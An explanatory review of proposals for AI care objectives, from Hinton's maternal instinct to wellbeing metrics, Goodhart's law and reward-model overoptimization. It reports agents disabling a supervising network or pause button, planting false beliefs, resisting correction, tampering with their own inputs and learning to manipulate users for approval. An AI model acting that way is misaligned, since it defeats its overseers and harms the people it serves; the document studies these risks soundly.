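Hibbard's comparison with a mother has become much more prominent since Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, made a similar one. Hinton expects AI agents to develop two subgoals, staying alive and gaining control. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reported his argument that people shouldn't try to dominate such systems. He wants developers to give AI "maternal instincts" because the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent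 being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

One worry is that a machine able to rewrite its own code could delete the instinct. Hinton's answer, according to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), is that a mother may long to sleep while her baby cries, but would not want to lose the instinct that gets her up, because she knows the baby would suffer. The same reasoning applies to objectives in general, because an agent has to judge any change to its objective by the objective it has now. If Maria's agent cares about her welfare, it would see becoming an agent that doesn't care as a bad outcome.

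The objective is broad. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* quotes a slide from a talk in Toronto describing AI that wants people to be happy and to realise their potential. Hinton called the proposal the best he could do so far.

A mother responds to her baby without consulting it. She knows from the cry that something is wrong, and she decides whether the baby needs milk, sleep or a clean nappy. A decent mother doesn't ignore the cry, but it isn't permission, which a baby can't give. This approach suits a being that can't manage its own affairs. Maria can manage hers, so an agent that treated her words only as a sign of what she needs would be treating her like someone who can't.

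The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a longtime friend of Hinton's, made a similar point in a CNN story carried by KVIA, calling his proposal "the wrong way to frame it". She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Hinton openly accepts part of this consequence. According to an opinion piece on TechCentral.ie, he prefers mothers to assistants because people can fire an assistant but not their mother. The piece calls the metaphor sexist and says the idea of a maternal instinct in humans is contested. It also cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, for whom care in humans depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. A machine could at best simulate caring, and the simulation might not survive a change of incentives. Thagard's point does not rule out the proposal, since what matters for Maria is how the agent behaves, but it means nobody can assume that an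 agent's care would be as stable as a human mother's.

*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses the writer Brian Christian's view that powerful AI could spoil people, as a bad caregiver does, until they became passive. An agent that shops for Maria, reminds her about her pills and arranges all her company might leave her with little reason to ring anyone herself. The paper also argues that caring is not good in itself, because members of a drug cartel care about their operation too. On its account, people form their values through what they do and commit themselves to, rather than having fixed values waiting to be elicited. If that is right, Maria may have no settled preference about company until she has spent time with people.

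### An attempt to build it

Hinton's proposal was still theoretical in October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026). The following month, in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) tried to implement part of it in a tiny simulated world. He reasoned that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother, so he had a "mother" network raise a "child" network to look after other people.

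In this world Anna and Béla sometimes get thirsty. When one of them asks for water, the child has two steps to bring it. It can also spend a step on its own task, which earns it a reward, or replace the water, which may be poisoned. Balogh fixed in advance what counts as harm. An action scores 1 if it brings relief or does no harm, 0.2 if someone goes without water past the deadline, and 0 if someone is poisoned. The child learns to predict these scores, taking account of what each action leaves possible later. A veto then limits it to actions with a predicted score of at least 0.5, if there are any, and it chooses the one it prefers among those.

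Balogh tried gentler methods before settling on a veto. Suppose the child gets 3 points of thanks for helping and a penalty for causing harm. With a penalty of 10, it neglects people once its own task is worth more than 13 points, and with a penalty of 1,000, the threshold is 1,003. Any fixed penalty fails if the child's other rewards can grow without limit. An agent for Maria would have the same problem if it treated her welfare as one more item to trade against finishing its tasks.

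The child also has to look ahead. If the water is poisoned and two steps remain, carrying on with its own task harms nobody immediately, but leaves only harmful options on the next step. Replacing the water is the only move that keeps a good option open. The children found this move without a demonstration.

Balogh also proved a version of what Yoshida and Man had observed. If neither a learner's objective nor its inputs depend on what happens to the other person, it learns exactly the same behaviour when the definitions of harm and benefit are swapped. In his simulation, a child with no measure of harm still let people go without water, even though it received Anna's thirst as an input.

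Care survived well in this world after the mother had gone. The protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes, and they completed all 270 episodes of a companion task about speaking to people without a harmful word. But when Balogh let the child disable the mother during its upbringing, it did so once its own task became worth more than about 1.2 times the thanks for helping. The child still followed its rules about the people it served, but those rules did not cover its supervisor. Balogh has no general result on whether a child would choose to keep its concern for others, and Hinton's argument depends most on the claim that it would.

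During the upbringing, the mother checks what the child proposes to do. Afterwards the child relies on what it has learned and doesn't consult her. It doesn't ask Anna anything either, because she says she is thirsty, and everyone who is thirsty wants water. Early versions that learned people by name failed a newcomer, Cili, in a quarter to a third of cases. Balogh solved this by replacing names with 27 roles that describe each situation, such as whether someone needs help and how much time is left. A measure learned with two people then worked unchanged with 128. This generalises impressively, but it does so by leaving out what distinguishes one person from another. Maria has made no request, and a visit that would please most lonely people might distress her.

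### Rewarding human power

The agent could avoid that difficulty by not deciding what is good for Maria at all. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes that an agent should increase people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of goals they might have. The agent neither knows nor guesses which goals they actually have. Heitzig and Potham regard this as an advantage because preferences change and behaviour never fully reveals them.

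The agent lists possible goals and estimates the probability *p* that the person could achieve each one if she tried. With the setting they use in their experiment, her power is

log₂ Σ *p*².

If Maria can reliably get whichever of two outcomes she chooses, the sum is 1² + 1² = 2 and her power is 1 bit, equivalent to one free yes-or-no choice. If she can instead choose between two gambles, each with two equally likely outcomes, she can reach four outcomes with a probability of ½ each. The sum is then 4 × (½)² = 1, and her power is 0. Because the probabilities are squared, the agent prefers giving people reliable options to giving them many uncertain ones.

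When the agent serves several people, it calculates 1 ÷ 2^power for each of them and tries to keep the total low. Taking away Maria's last yes-or-no choice raises her term from ½ to 1. If the man downstairs already has one such choice, his term is ½, and giving him more options lowers it by less than ½ because it always stays above 0. So the agent could never justify taking Maria's last choice by empowering him.

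Heitzig and Potham tested a simplified robot in a grid of cells where a locked door separated a person from part of the grid. They did not tell the robot that she wanted to reach a particular cell beyond the door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of her way.

This agent does ask, for reasons that follow from its objective. It sometimes checks before obeying a command, because people make mistakes and asking again reduces them. If the action is irreversible, waiting also lets the person keep the choice for longer. In one minimal model, where the person errs 10% of the time, the robot checks twice and then obeys, since a command it never obeyed would not be a real option for her. The agent also limits how many options it offers, to avoid overwhelming people. The best number rises with how reliably a person picks the option she wants,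 from about two to about six as the theory's reliability parameter goes from 1 to 2.

Such an agent would probably not book a visitor for Maria on its own initiative. It might tell her about the service, set up a single button for requesting a visit, and make cancelling just as easy. It would ask whether she meant what she said, but would have no reason to ask whether she was lonely unless loneliness limited what she could do.

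The main weakness of the approach as an account of welfare is that it measures power rather than wellbeing itself. Heitzig and Potham call power essential for wellbeing, but a person can have many options and still be miserable. The formula also gives each possible goal the same weight. If the agent's list includes each soup as a separate goal, a reliable choice among eight soups is worth 3 bits, while a choice about whether to see another human being is worth 1.

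The paper also describes stranger consequences. If the robot has a button that pauses it and one that destroys it, it will generally leave only the pause button working, because destroying it would permanently deprive the person of its help. If it considers itself very helpful, it may disable the pause button as well. It might also give people false beliefs about each other if those beliefs would help them achieve their goals. The paper recommends that independent researchers try to break the approach before anyone relies on it.

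### Wellbeing metrics as objectives

Psychologists and economists have long measured wellbeing with surveys, and some researchers want AI systems to optimise those measures. In *Positive AI*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024) write that this is appealing because a wellbeing measure can cover many of people's worries about technology, from misinformation to inequality, and because there is already a large body of research on how to construct one. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in 2018 that wellbeing should be the goal of AI.

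Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) offer one of the most developed versions in *Optimising for Flourishing*. They take flourishing to be a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good, including her circumstances. Existing surveys cover six areas: life satisfaction, physical and mental health, purpose, character, relationships and financial security. Ruan and colleagues add communities and the planet, and combine self-reports with records and observed behaviour. Their approach is close to an objective list theory of wellbeing, with people's own satisfaction as one item.

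They also propose a *Return on Flourishing*, modelled on the financial return on an investment. It compares the improvement a system causes with its costs and risks, and counts only the difference from what would have happened anyway. If Maria's sister was about to move in, a volunteer's visits would get little credit for Maria's better mood.

A single overall score could hide serious losses. Suppose an agent persuades Maria to move to sheltered housing. Her score for social relationships rises from 3 to 8, her score for meaning falls from 7 to 3, and the other four stay at 6. Her average rises slightly, from 5.7 to 5.8, although she has lost much of what made her life worthwhile to her. Ruan and colleagues therefore want safeguards that stop gains in one area from cancelling out unacceptable losses in another.

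In this approach, people are consulted in advance. Researchers survey people about how their lives are going, the public helps decide which areas matter and how much, and the agent then works towards the resulting measure. This answers Hibbard's worry that people would be swamped, because nobody has to rule on individual cases. But Maria may never have taken part in the survey, and if she did, she gave general answers about her life. The agent could not infer from a score of 4 out of 10 for social relationships whether she wants a stranger in her kitchen on Tuesday.

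Ruan and colleagues say their framework is not ready to serve as an AI system's reward. Nobody has tested it in a field trial, and its weights have no empirical basis yet. Van der Maden and colleagues point out that wellbeing changes slowly while AI systems adjust their behaviour quickly, a further problem that better data alone would not solve. Maria's agent makes dozens of small decisions a week, but her satisfaction with her life might take a year to change. By then it would be hard to tell whether the visitors, the new pills or the spring weather had made the difference. An agent that needs feedback sooner has to rely on something that changes faster, such as the look on her face in the morning.

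## Would such an agent pursue the signs of happiness in place of happiness?

Maria smiles at visitors out of politeness, and the effort tires her. If her agent's objective is to maximize the reading from the device on her kitchen table, and the device counts a polite smile as happiness, the agent will keep sending strangers to visit her. Between 2003 and 2008, Yudkowsky and Hibbard argued about whether a far more powerful machine would make the same kind of mistake on a much larger scale.

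### The dispute over smiles

In a May 2003 mailing-list discussion, Hibbard proposed a law for any learning machine above a certain computing power, perhaps 10¹⁵ operations per second. The law would require human happiness to be the machine's only initial reward, and experts in human behaviour would train the system that recognised happiness. Yudkowsky answered that a euphoric drug would satisfy this reward, and so would quintillions of tiny mannequins. He said the machine would seem to work until it could replace people with mannequins.

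Hibbard replied that intelligence means predicting the long-term effects of one's behaviour. A baby at first values its mother's warmth, milk and smiles, and as it learns, these simple values grow into a rich attachment to her. He argued that an intelligent machine would likewise learn to associate happiness with family, friends, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He added that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

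Hibbard's example shows that a mind can start from simple signs and end up caring about the person behind them, but not that every intelligent mind would. He rejects the tape recording because he cares about his wife, but a machine that cared only about the sound would have no reason to reject it.

The objection appeared again in a 2006 draft book chapter, with tiny smiley faces in place of the mannequins. Yudkowsky gave the fullest version in 2008, in *Magical Categories*. It goes roughly as follows.

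1. The machine learns what happiness is from examples that people have labelled.
2. Endlessly many concepts fit those examples, and they disagree about cases outside them.
3. The machine's own way of generalising selects one of these concepts, which may not be the one people had in mind.
4. A powerful enough machine will meet cases unlike any of the examples, and will be able to create them.
5. It will make whatever its concept accepts most cheaply.
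6. So it will probably fill the world with things that are not happy people.

A small example shows why the second premise is true. A strip of three pixels, each black or white, can show 8 images. A concept sorts every image into "yes" or "no", so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible concepts. After someone has labelled five images, 8 concepts still fit the labels, and they differ in how they sort the other three. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side has 2^65,536 possible versions, so even a billion labels leave almost all of them unlabelled.

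Yudkowsky supports the third premise with a story about the US Army, which he has never managed to trace and which may not be true. Researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, and it then sorted 100 new photographs perfectly. In the Pentagon's own tests, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. The 100 new photographs did not reveal this because they came from the same cloudy and sunny days.

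The fourth premise also covers cases that people have not settled. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose case raised the question of whether switching off life support would be murder. Pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece would not help a machine answer that question, because nobody then had to think about life support.

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, thought the smiley faces rested on contradictory assumptions. His argument is shorter.

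1. A machine that could fill the galaxy with anything would have to be extremely intelligent.
2. An extremely intelligent machine can tell a tiny picture from a human face.
3. So no machine could both fill the galaxy with smiley faces and be unable to tell them from people.

Yudkowsky can accept all of this, which is intuitive and, according to *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, probably what most lay people think. He told Hibbard in June 2006 that of course the machine could tell the two apart, since it only has to detect that the images differ. Deciding which images count as happiness is a separate task, because nothing in a picture shows which category it belongs in. A network that learned to detect tanks would have seemed just as stupid if the army had wanted to detect sunny days.

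### What the machine knows and what its objective counts

Hibbard asked Yudkowsky whether he was predicting a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness. The distinction is useful because their exchange repeatedly conflates whether the machine can recognise happiness with whether its objective refers to happiness. In Maria's flat, one can be true without the other.

| | Objective counts the device's reading | Objective counts Maria's happiness |
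|---|---|---|
| **Agent can't tell polite smiles from happy ones** | Books strangers, and has no reason to check | Books strangers by mistake, and has a reason to ask her |
| **Agent can tell them apart** | Books strangers anyway | Stops booking them |

Hibbard's argument moves the agent from the top row to the bottom row. Yudkowsky worries about the left-hand column, where more intelligence only makes the agent better at raising the reading. Hibbard's 2001 design seems to belong in that column, because its built-in recogniser would still determine what counted as happiness, however clever the rest of the machine became. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that an AI isn't given its code to review and return if the code does the wrong thing, because the AI "*is* the code".

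He added that correction would come too late. While the machine is weak, it can't make tiny smiley faces, so nobody shows it that they are the wrong answer. By the time it can make them, a vast number of smiley faces would far outweigh its programmers' frowns.

By then Hibbard had replaced the fixed recogniser with one that keeps learning and is rewarded when people agree with it. He said he would step in if anyone tried to build a machine from his 2001 paper. He also gave a better answer than the one about contradictory assumptions, arguing that people agree about most classifications, which is how they understand each other, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as they do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them.

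In this version of Hibbard's proposal, the recogniser itself is intelligent, so it would probably handle smiley faces, since hardly anyone thinks a smiley face is a human being. But the machine now has to learn what counts as people agreeing with it, and the same problem arises there. Yudkowsky suggested that such a machine might make tiny speakers that chirp approval, or huge numbers of whatever else its concept of agreement accepted. Hibbard also relies on human consensus, which is missing in cases like Schiavo's, as he partly conceded when he allowed that some cases are ambiguous.

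Another member of the list, Robin Lee Powell, raised a problem that doesn't depend on any misclassification. A machine that wanted people to be happy could find the pleasure centres in their brains and leave them switched on. Hibbard answered that most people wouldn't recognise this as long-term life satisfaction, so the machine wouldn't either. He asked why it would do something that Powell could see people wouldn't want. Powell replied that he cared about what people say they want, whereas Hibbard's machine cared only about what makes them happy. Hibbard considered what people say an important part of how they express their emotions. On that view, the machine would treat Maria's "no" to a visitor as one more sign of how she feels.

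### An agent that corrupts its own inputs

Instead of changing the world by making tiny mannequins, an agent could interfere with what it sees. Maria's agent might play its own camera a recording of her laughing at her sister's jokes. The readings would rise to their maximum without making her any happier.

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau formalised this in 2011 as a *delusion box*, a program that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) sets out their argument. Suppose the highest possible reward is 1 per step, the agent averages 0.6 by honest work, and it gives the box a probability *P* of existing. Using the box is worth at least *P*. Not using it is worth at most 0.6*P* + (1 − *P*), which assumes that honest work would earn the full reward of 1 if the box did not exist.

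At *P* = 0.5, honest work could be worth up to 0.8 and the box might be worth only 0.5. At *P* = 0.8, the box is worth at least 0.8 and honest work at most 0.68. An agent that explores can become almost certain that the box exists, and then it uses the box. Ring and Orseau argued that this holds for agents that maximise reward, agents that seek a goal defined by what they observe, and agents that try to predict their next observation. The exception was agents that seek new knowledge, which have no consistent use for observations they have made up themselves.

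The behaviour is often called *wireheading*, after an experiment in which rats pressed a bar to send current to the reward centres of their brains and neglected to eat.

### Objectives about the world

Hibbard's remedy was to change what the objective refers to. His dogs were out of sight as he wrote, but he believed that they were resting in the kitchen, and he judged from this belief that they were reasonably happy. He had no wish to fool himself about them, because his concern was for the dogs and not for any particular sight of them. He proposed that an agent should work in the same way, in two steps. It first infers a model of the world from everything it has observed and done. It then calculates utility from the model:

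utility = Σ *P*(state | what the agent has observed and done) × value(state).

The sum covers all the states the world might be in. Because the model includes the agent's own actions, the agent knows when it has tampered with its camera, and it learns nothing about Maria from a laughing face that it put there itself.

One of Hibbard's two worked examples is a switch that stays in position for four steps and is then reset at random. The agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts the next position. It can also override its view of the switch and see whatever it likes, but it keeps watching because that scores higher. By watching, it is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the fourth, which gives 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875 points per step. If it overrode its view, it would have to guess every time and would average 0.5.

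The same reasoning applies to Maria. Suppose she wants company on half of all days and quiet on the rest. A day that suits her is worth 10, and any other day is worth 0. An agent that watches, listens and asks might judge nine days in ten correctly, for an average of 9. One that plays itself a recording has to guess, for an average of 5. If its objective were the reading, playing the recording would be its best option. An agent whose objective refers to Maria therefore has a reason to keep its information accurate, and so a reason to consult her.

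The remedy has limits, several of which Hibbard acknowledged. He showed that it works in two small examples but offered no proof for agents in general. The reasoning also applies only if the world involves some chance, because an agent that had learned the rules of a perfectly predictable world would no longer need to look. That Maria is not perfectly predictable is a mild assumption. The agent's model can also be wrong. In a later example of Hibbard's, an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while trying to dry its hair.

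The more important gap arises because the designer must specify the objective before the agent has learned its model. The objective therefore has to begin as a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", which the agent later matches with something in the model. The description may match nothing, or more than one thing. "Maria is happy" might match her state of mind, her behaviour in company, or her facial expression. Yudkowsky's argument about examples applies fully to this matching step. Hibbard's remedy stops the agent from deceiving itself about whatever it has matched, but it can't ensure that the match is right.

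If an agent wrongly matched "happy" with "smiling", the mistake could also be hard to undo. Hibbard proved that an agent of this general kind will not choose to change its own utility function, provided that nothing outside can tamper with its program and that it changes itself only for a strict gain. This supports Hinton's hope that a caring machine would want to stay caring. But the proof holds whether or not the utility function is good, so it applies equally to an agent that has made this mistake and resists correction.

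### Asking simulated people

The remedy also leaves open what the agent does to people, who are part of the world its model describes. An operation that left Maria permanently smiling or elated would change Maria herself, not just what the camera records. Yudkowsky made this point in 2008, writing that a machine with a perfect concept of a human smile would still wire people's faces into smiles.

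In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) came to accept much the same point, writing that his 2001 proposal might lead AI agents to alter people so that they expressed more happiness. He relied on learning about people in much greater detail, and didn't adopt Yudkowsky's view that human-labelled examples are the wrong place to start.

He reasoned that only a powerful AI can learn human values accurately, but that such an AI is dangerous until it has learned them. He therefore split the work between two agents. The first observes society and builds a model of it without acting. Because learning requires interaction, many limited assistants talk to people on its behalf. Each talks to only one person, so that none develops a picture of society as a whole. The second agent uses the finished model to choose actions.

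The acting agent judges a possible future by having a model of each person rate it from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, the model represents the person as they would be in that future, so the agent could raise the rating by changing the person. If it gave Maria an implant that kept her elated, the elated Maria would presumably rate her life at 1. Hibbard's answer was to have the present Maria do the rating. The agent shows a simulation of her present self an interactive picture of the future with the implant, and after exploring it she might rate it 0.1. Her later self's rating isn't used, so the agent gains nothing by changing what she will want later.

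The agent then averages the ratings of all the simulated people, giving more weight to improvements for those with low ratings. Each person contributes between 0 and 1, and a person who gives every future the same rating has no effect on the choice. The agent has to relearn the ratings regularly, because Hibbard thought it would be catastrophic for machines to keep enforcing the values of an earlier time. But an agent that pursues today's ratings may try to prevent them from being updated. Partly to deal with this problem, Hibbard proposed that the agent should also model itself.

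People's own judgements are central to this design, as they were to Hibbard's earlier ones, but here they are simulated. Hibbard thought that the agent would compare far too many possible futures for real people to rate, and that it could learn to predict their ratings much as long-married couples learn to finish each other's sentences. The real Maria would talk to her assistant during the learning stage, and after that it would not need to consult her about particular decisions. Hibbard also suggested a contract under which people consent to be modelled in return for having their values count.

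Couples also misjudge each other, and even a spouse who knows you well shouldn't consent on your behalf. The simulation is likely to be least reliable about futures that differ most from anything Maria has discussed, which are also the futures that a powerful agent can newly bring about. Even a perfect simulation would show only how she rates an outcome, not that she has agreed to it. Hibbard called his agents "very intrusive" and said the design went against his somewhat libertarian instincts.

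### What modern models change

Today's AI systems easily distinguish a smiling person from a smiley face. They can also explain why someone might smile through a visit she didn't want. This bears on Yudkowsky's third premise, that a machine may not generalise as we do. In 2008 he compared Hibbard's idea with an old hope of making a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing games. Something close to this later worked for Go, which had been harder for computers than chess. A network from DeepMind's AlphaGo, choosing its moves without looking ahead, won 85% of its games against a strong conventional program. AlphaGo's full strength depended on looking ahead, and a life, unlike a game, has no clear winner. Still, networks trained on large amounts of human data have turned out to generalise more like people than Yudkowsky's essay suggested.

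Readers of the dispute disagree about how much this matters. Some point out that the 2008 essay describes the real problem as one of communication, meaning how to convey the boundaries of a word like "good" through examples. If a machine can learn those boundaries fairly well while it is still too weak to do much harm, its makers could use its concept of happiness as the objective and correct mistakes early, which is roughly what Hibbard hoped for.

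The other side replies that a machine may understand happiness and still pursue something else, so its understanding was never the main issue. The 2006 messages support this reading, since Yudkowsky said in them that the machine could tell smiley faces from people. Defenders of his view add that happiness is a harder concept than "smile", and that people who label examples can only mark what *looks* happy to them, so an excellent learner might learn exactly that. Yudkowsky's writing supports both readings. The success of modern models weakens his claim that examples can't convey such a concept, at least for familiar cases, but it doesn't undermine his distinction between knowing what happiness is and pursuing it.

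A recogniser's reliability also depends on who chooses the cases it judges. A recogniser that misjudges one case in a million will almost never be wrong if it only looks at the expressions that cross Maria's face. But if an agent can search through ten million possible ways of getting a high score, about ten of them will be errors, and the agent will choose one of those whenever it is easier than making Maria happy. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and it means that a recogniser's accuracy on ordinary photographs is weak evidence that it is safe to use as an objective.

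Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, is more optimistic about language models. Living things have goals of their own because evolution eliminated organisms that failed to maintain themselves, whereas a language model produces text for people and takes its goals from their requests. It learns human values along with knowledge from what people have written. Heylighen argues that intelligence requires values of some kind, because without them a mind couldn't judge what is relevant and would face too many possibilities to choose. He concludes that the task is to make models apply the ethical values they have learned.

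*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI probably won't adopt a preference just because the idea appears in its training data. That data includes the idea of free people getting what they want, but caring about people in the right way is "a narrow target".

Heylighen is right that a useful agent needs a sense of what matters to people, but a confidence trickster has that too, so his argument doesn't show that the agent will use it for their benefit. He also accepts that agents trained by reward exploit badly chosen measures, and he doubts that any single score could capture what people value. Following the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, he thinks of a goal as keeping many things within acceptable limits. An agent with such a goal would try to make sure that Maria had enough company,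 rest, health and privacy, rather than make her smile as much as possible. Ruan and colleagues similarly wanted to stop gains in one area of life from cancelling losses in another.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on how a model's makers train it to act after it has learned from human text. A language model in Maria's agent may know that people smile out of politeness. But if its makers then reward it based on her mood readings, each polite smile she gives a stranger will make it more likely to book another stranger.

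## What has happened when systems were trained on signs of human satisfaction?

An agent rewarded for Maria's mood readings will probably do her some good at first, because people tend to look happier when things are going well. Problems arise later, as the agent gets better at raising the readings. Their severity depends on the errors in the readings, and we can partly analyze this relationship mathematically. There is also evidence from language models trained on people's approval, including one used by hundreds of millions of people.

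### When raising a proxy stops helping

Call Maria's welfare under a given plan *G*, for goal, and the reading the plan produces *M*, for measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write

*M* = *G* + *ξ*,

where *ξ* is the gap between the two, a random error that differs from plan to plan. A visitor who wears Maria out but gets polite smiles has a large positive gap. The agent picks plans with a high *M*, and what matters to Maria is the average *G* of the plans it picks.

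That average depends on the tail of the gap, meaning how often extreme errors occur. Suppose a plan scores 6 points above average. If welfare and error both follow bell curves of the same width, the most likely explanation is that the plan is 3 points better than average and the reading is 3 points too high, because one 6-point deviation is much rarer than two 3-point ones. A higher reading still indicates a better plan, but the real improvement is only half as large as it looks. If the error has a heavy tail, so that huge errors are uncommon but not extremely rare, a single 6-point error becomes the more likely explanation, and the plan is probably about average.

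| Maria's welfare | Error in the reading | Effect of pushing the reading up |
|---|---|---|
| Occasionally extremely high | Extremes rarer than for welfare | Welfare keeps rising |
| Bell curve | Bell curve | Welfare keeps rising, more slowly than the reading |
| Has a ceiling | Moderate (exponential) tail | Welfare rises, then levels off |
| Has a ceiling | Heavy (power-law) tail | Welfare rises, then falls back to where it began |
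| Has no floor | Heaviest tail on the worst plans | Welfare can fall without limit |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful. If the error in a reading is independent of how good the plan is, an agent that selects plans by their readings does at least as well on average as one that picks at random, because a good plan always has a better chance of reaching a given score than a bad one. The agent can do worse than random only if bad plans tend to have the large positive errors, as flattery, drugs and forced smiles do.

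Thin tails don't always help in such cases. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied bell curves in which welfare and error are related. Let *a* be the variance of welfare, *b* the variance of the error, and *c* their covariance, which is negative when worse plans have larger errors. At high readings, each extra point comes with about

(*a* + *c*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

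points of welfare. If *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = 0, that is a gain of 0.2. If *c* = −1.5, it is a loss of 0.25. The result can't turn negative when welfare varies more than the error, which is the case that Majka and El-Mhamdi call benign.

### One bad plan in a thousand

Suppose the agent has 1,000 possible plans for Maria's week. For 999 of them, the reading matches her welfare exactly, and her welfare follows a bell curve centred on 0, with about two thirds of plans between −1 and +1. The remaining plan fills her flat with entertainers she feels obliged to smile at, which produces a reading of 10 but leaves her welfare at −5. The agent looks at a random sample of the plans and carries out the one with the highest reading.

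| Plans compared | Chance of the forced smiles | Average reading | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 5% | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 20% | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| 500 | 50% | 6.5 | −1.0 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 10.0 | −5.0 |

An agent that compares 10 of the 1,000 plans picks the bad one at most 1% of the time, because that plan is rarely among the 10. An agent that compares all 1,000 nearly always picks it. The reading rises with each row of the table, so anyone who watched only the reading would think the agent was improving.

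The reading would also pass an ordinary accuracy check, since its correlation with welfare across all 1,000 plans is about 0.89, where 1 is perfect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with a heavy-tailed error and a ceiling on the goal, a correlation of 0.9 can make it counterproductive to select more narrowly than roughly the top half of the options. Picking the top 1% safely would need a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are on the cautious side. In one of their examples where the goal also has a heavy tail, the harm begins only around the top one in four million.

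The gap can also grow because the system changes the person. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose suggestions shift its user's tastes, and evaluated it with a measure that underestimated the shift. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best version scored 56,539 on the goal, but the version that scored highest on the measure scored only 986 on the goal. They call this suggestive rather than compelling, since they built the example themselves.

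Maier, Maier and David (2025) conclude in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that harm is the plausible default under strong optimisation, that nobody can tell in advance when optimisation will become harmful, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need to limit how far they optimise. The worked example supports the second claim, since someone who tested the agent on 10 plans would probably never see the entertainers. The first claim is harder to assess because it depends on the errors in real proxies, which have to be studied through experiments.

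### Reward models

Most chatbots learn partly from a proxy for human approval. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict which answer people prefer. Its score then serves as the chatbot's reward. Like Hibbard's recogniser of happiness, the reward model learns from human judgements and is used in place of them.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a chatbot is optimised too hard for that score. Human judgements were too expensive to collect on the scale they needed, so they used a large fixed reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised a chatbot against those. The chatbot's score from the gold model rose and then fell, while its score from the smaller model kept climbing.

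In one method the chatbot wrote *n* answers and the reward model picked the best. The gain in the gold score followed the formula

*d* × (*α* − *β* × *d*),

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the chatbot would otherwise produce, and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at *d* = *α* ÷ 2*β*, and at twice that distance it has vanished. Gao and colleagues arrived at the formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Training by reinforcement learning produced a slightly different curve with the same rise and fall. Bigger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were little better than chance.

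If the reward model's errors had been bell-shaped and independent of the quality of the answers, the gold score would have kept rising. It fell, so the errors either had another shape or were related to quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the amount of data limits the gain. With *N* comparisons and an optimisation budget *K*, which is *d* squared, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

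√min(log *N*, *K*).

Optimisation therefore helps until *K* reaches about log *N*, where *N* is the number of comparisons. Beyond that, it risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *N* but raises the attainable gain by only about 41%. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula explained 97–99% of the variation in their results.

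Taken at face value, the formula implies that an agent with only 500 comparisons from Maria could reach about 70% of the gain available from 300,000. That is probably too hopeful, given the threshold of 2,000 that Gao and colleagues found. Still, both studies suggest that a proxy is useful if developers optimize for it lightly and in proportion to how much it has learned. Neither study can show whether approval tracks welfare. The gold model is a model of people's ratings, so a chatbot that scored perfectly on it might still be bad for the people it talked to.

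### Learning which users to manipulate

Developers can also train on feedback from users, such as thumbs-up ratings, which costs them almost nothing to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the possible effects of such training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely, and had other language models play the users. In each round, they collected conversations with positive or negative feedback, trained the model on them, and started the next round with the updated model.

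They built four settings:

- In *therapy-talk*, users described a temptation, such as drugs or theft, and liked being encouraged.
- In *booking-assistance*, users wanted a flight or similar, but the booking tool returned an error that they could not see.
- In *action-advice*, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave their ratings after deciding.
- In *political-questions*, users revealed their views by the way they asked, and liked agreement.

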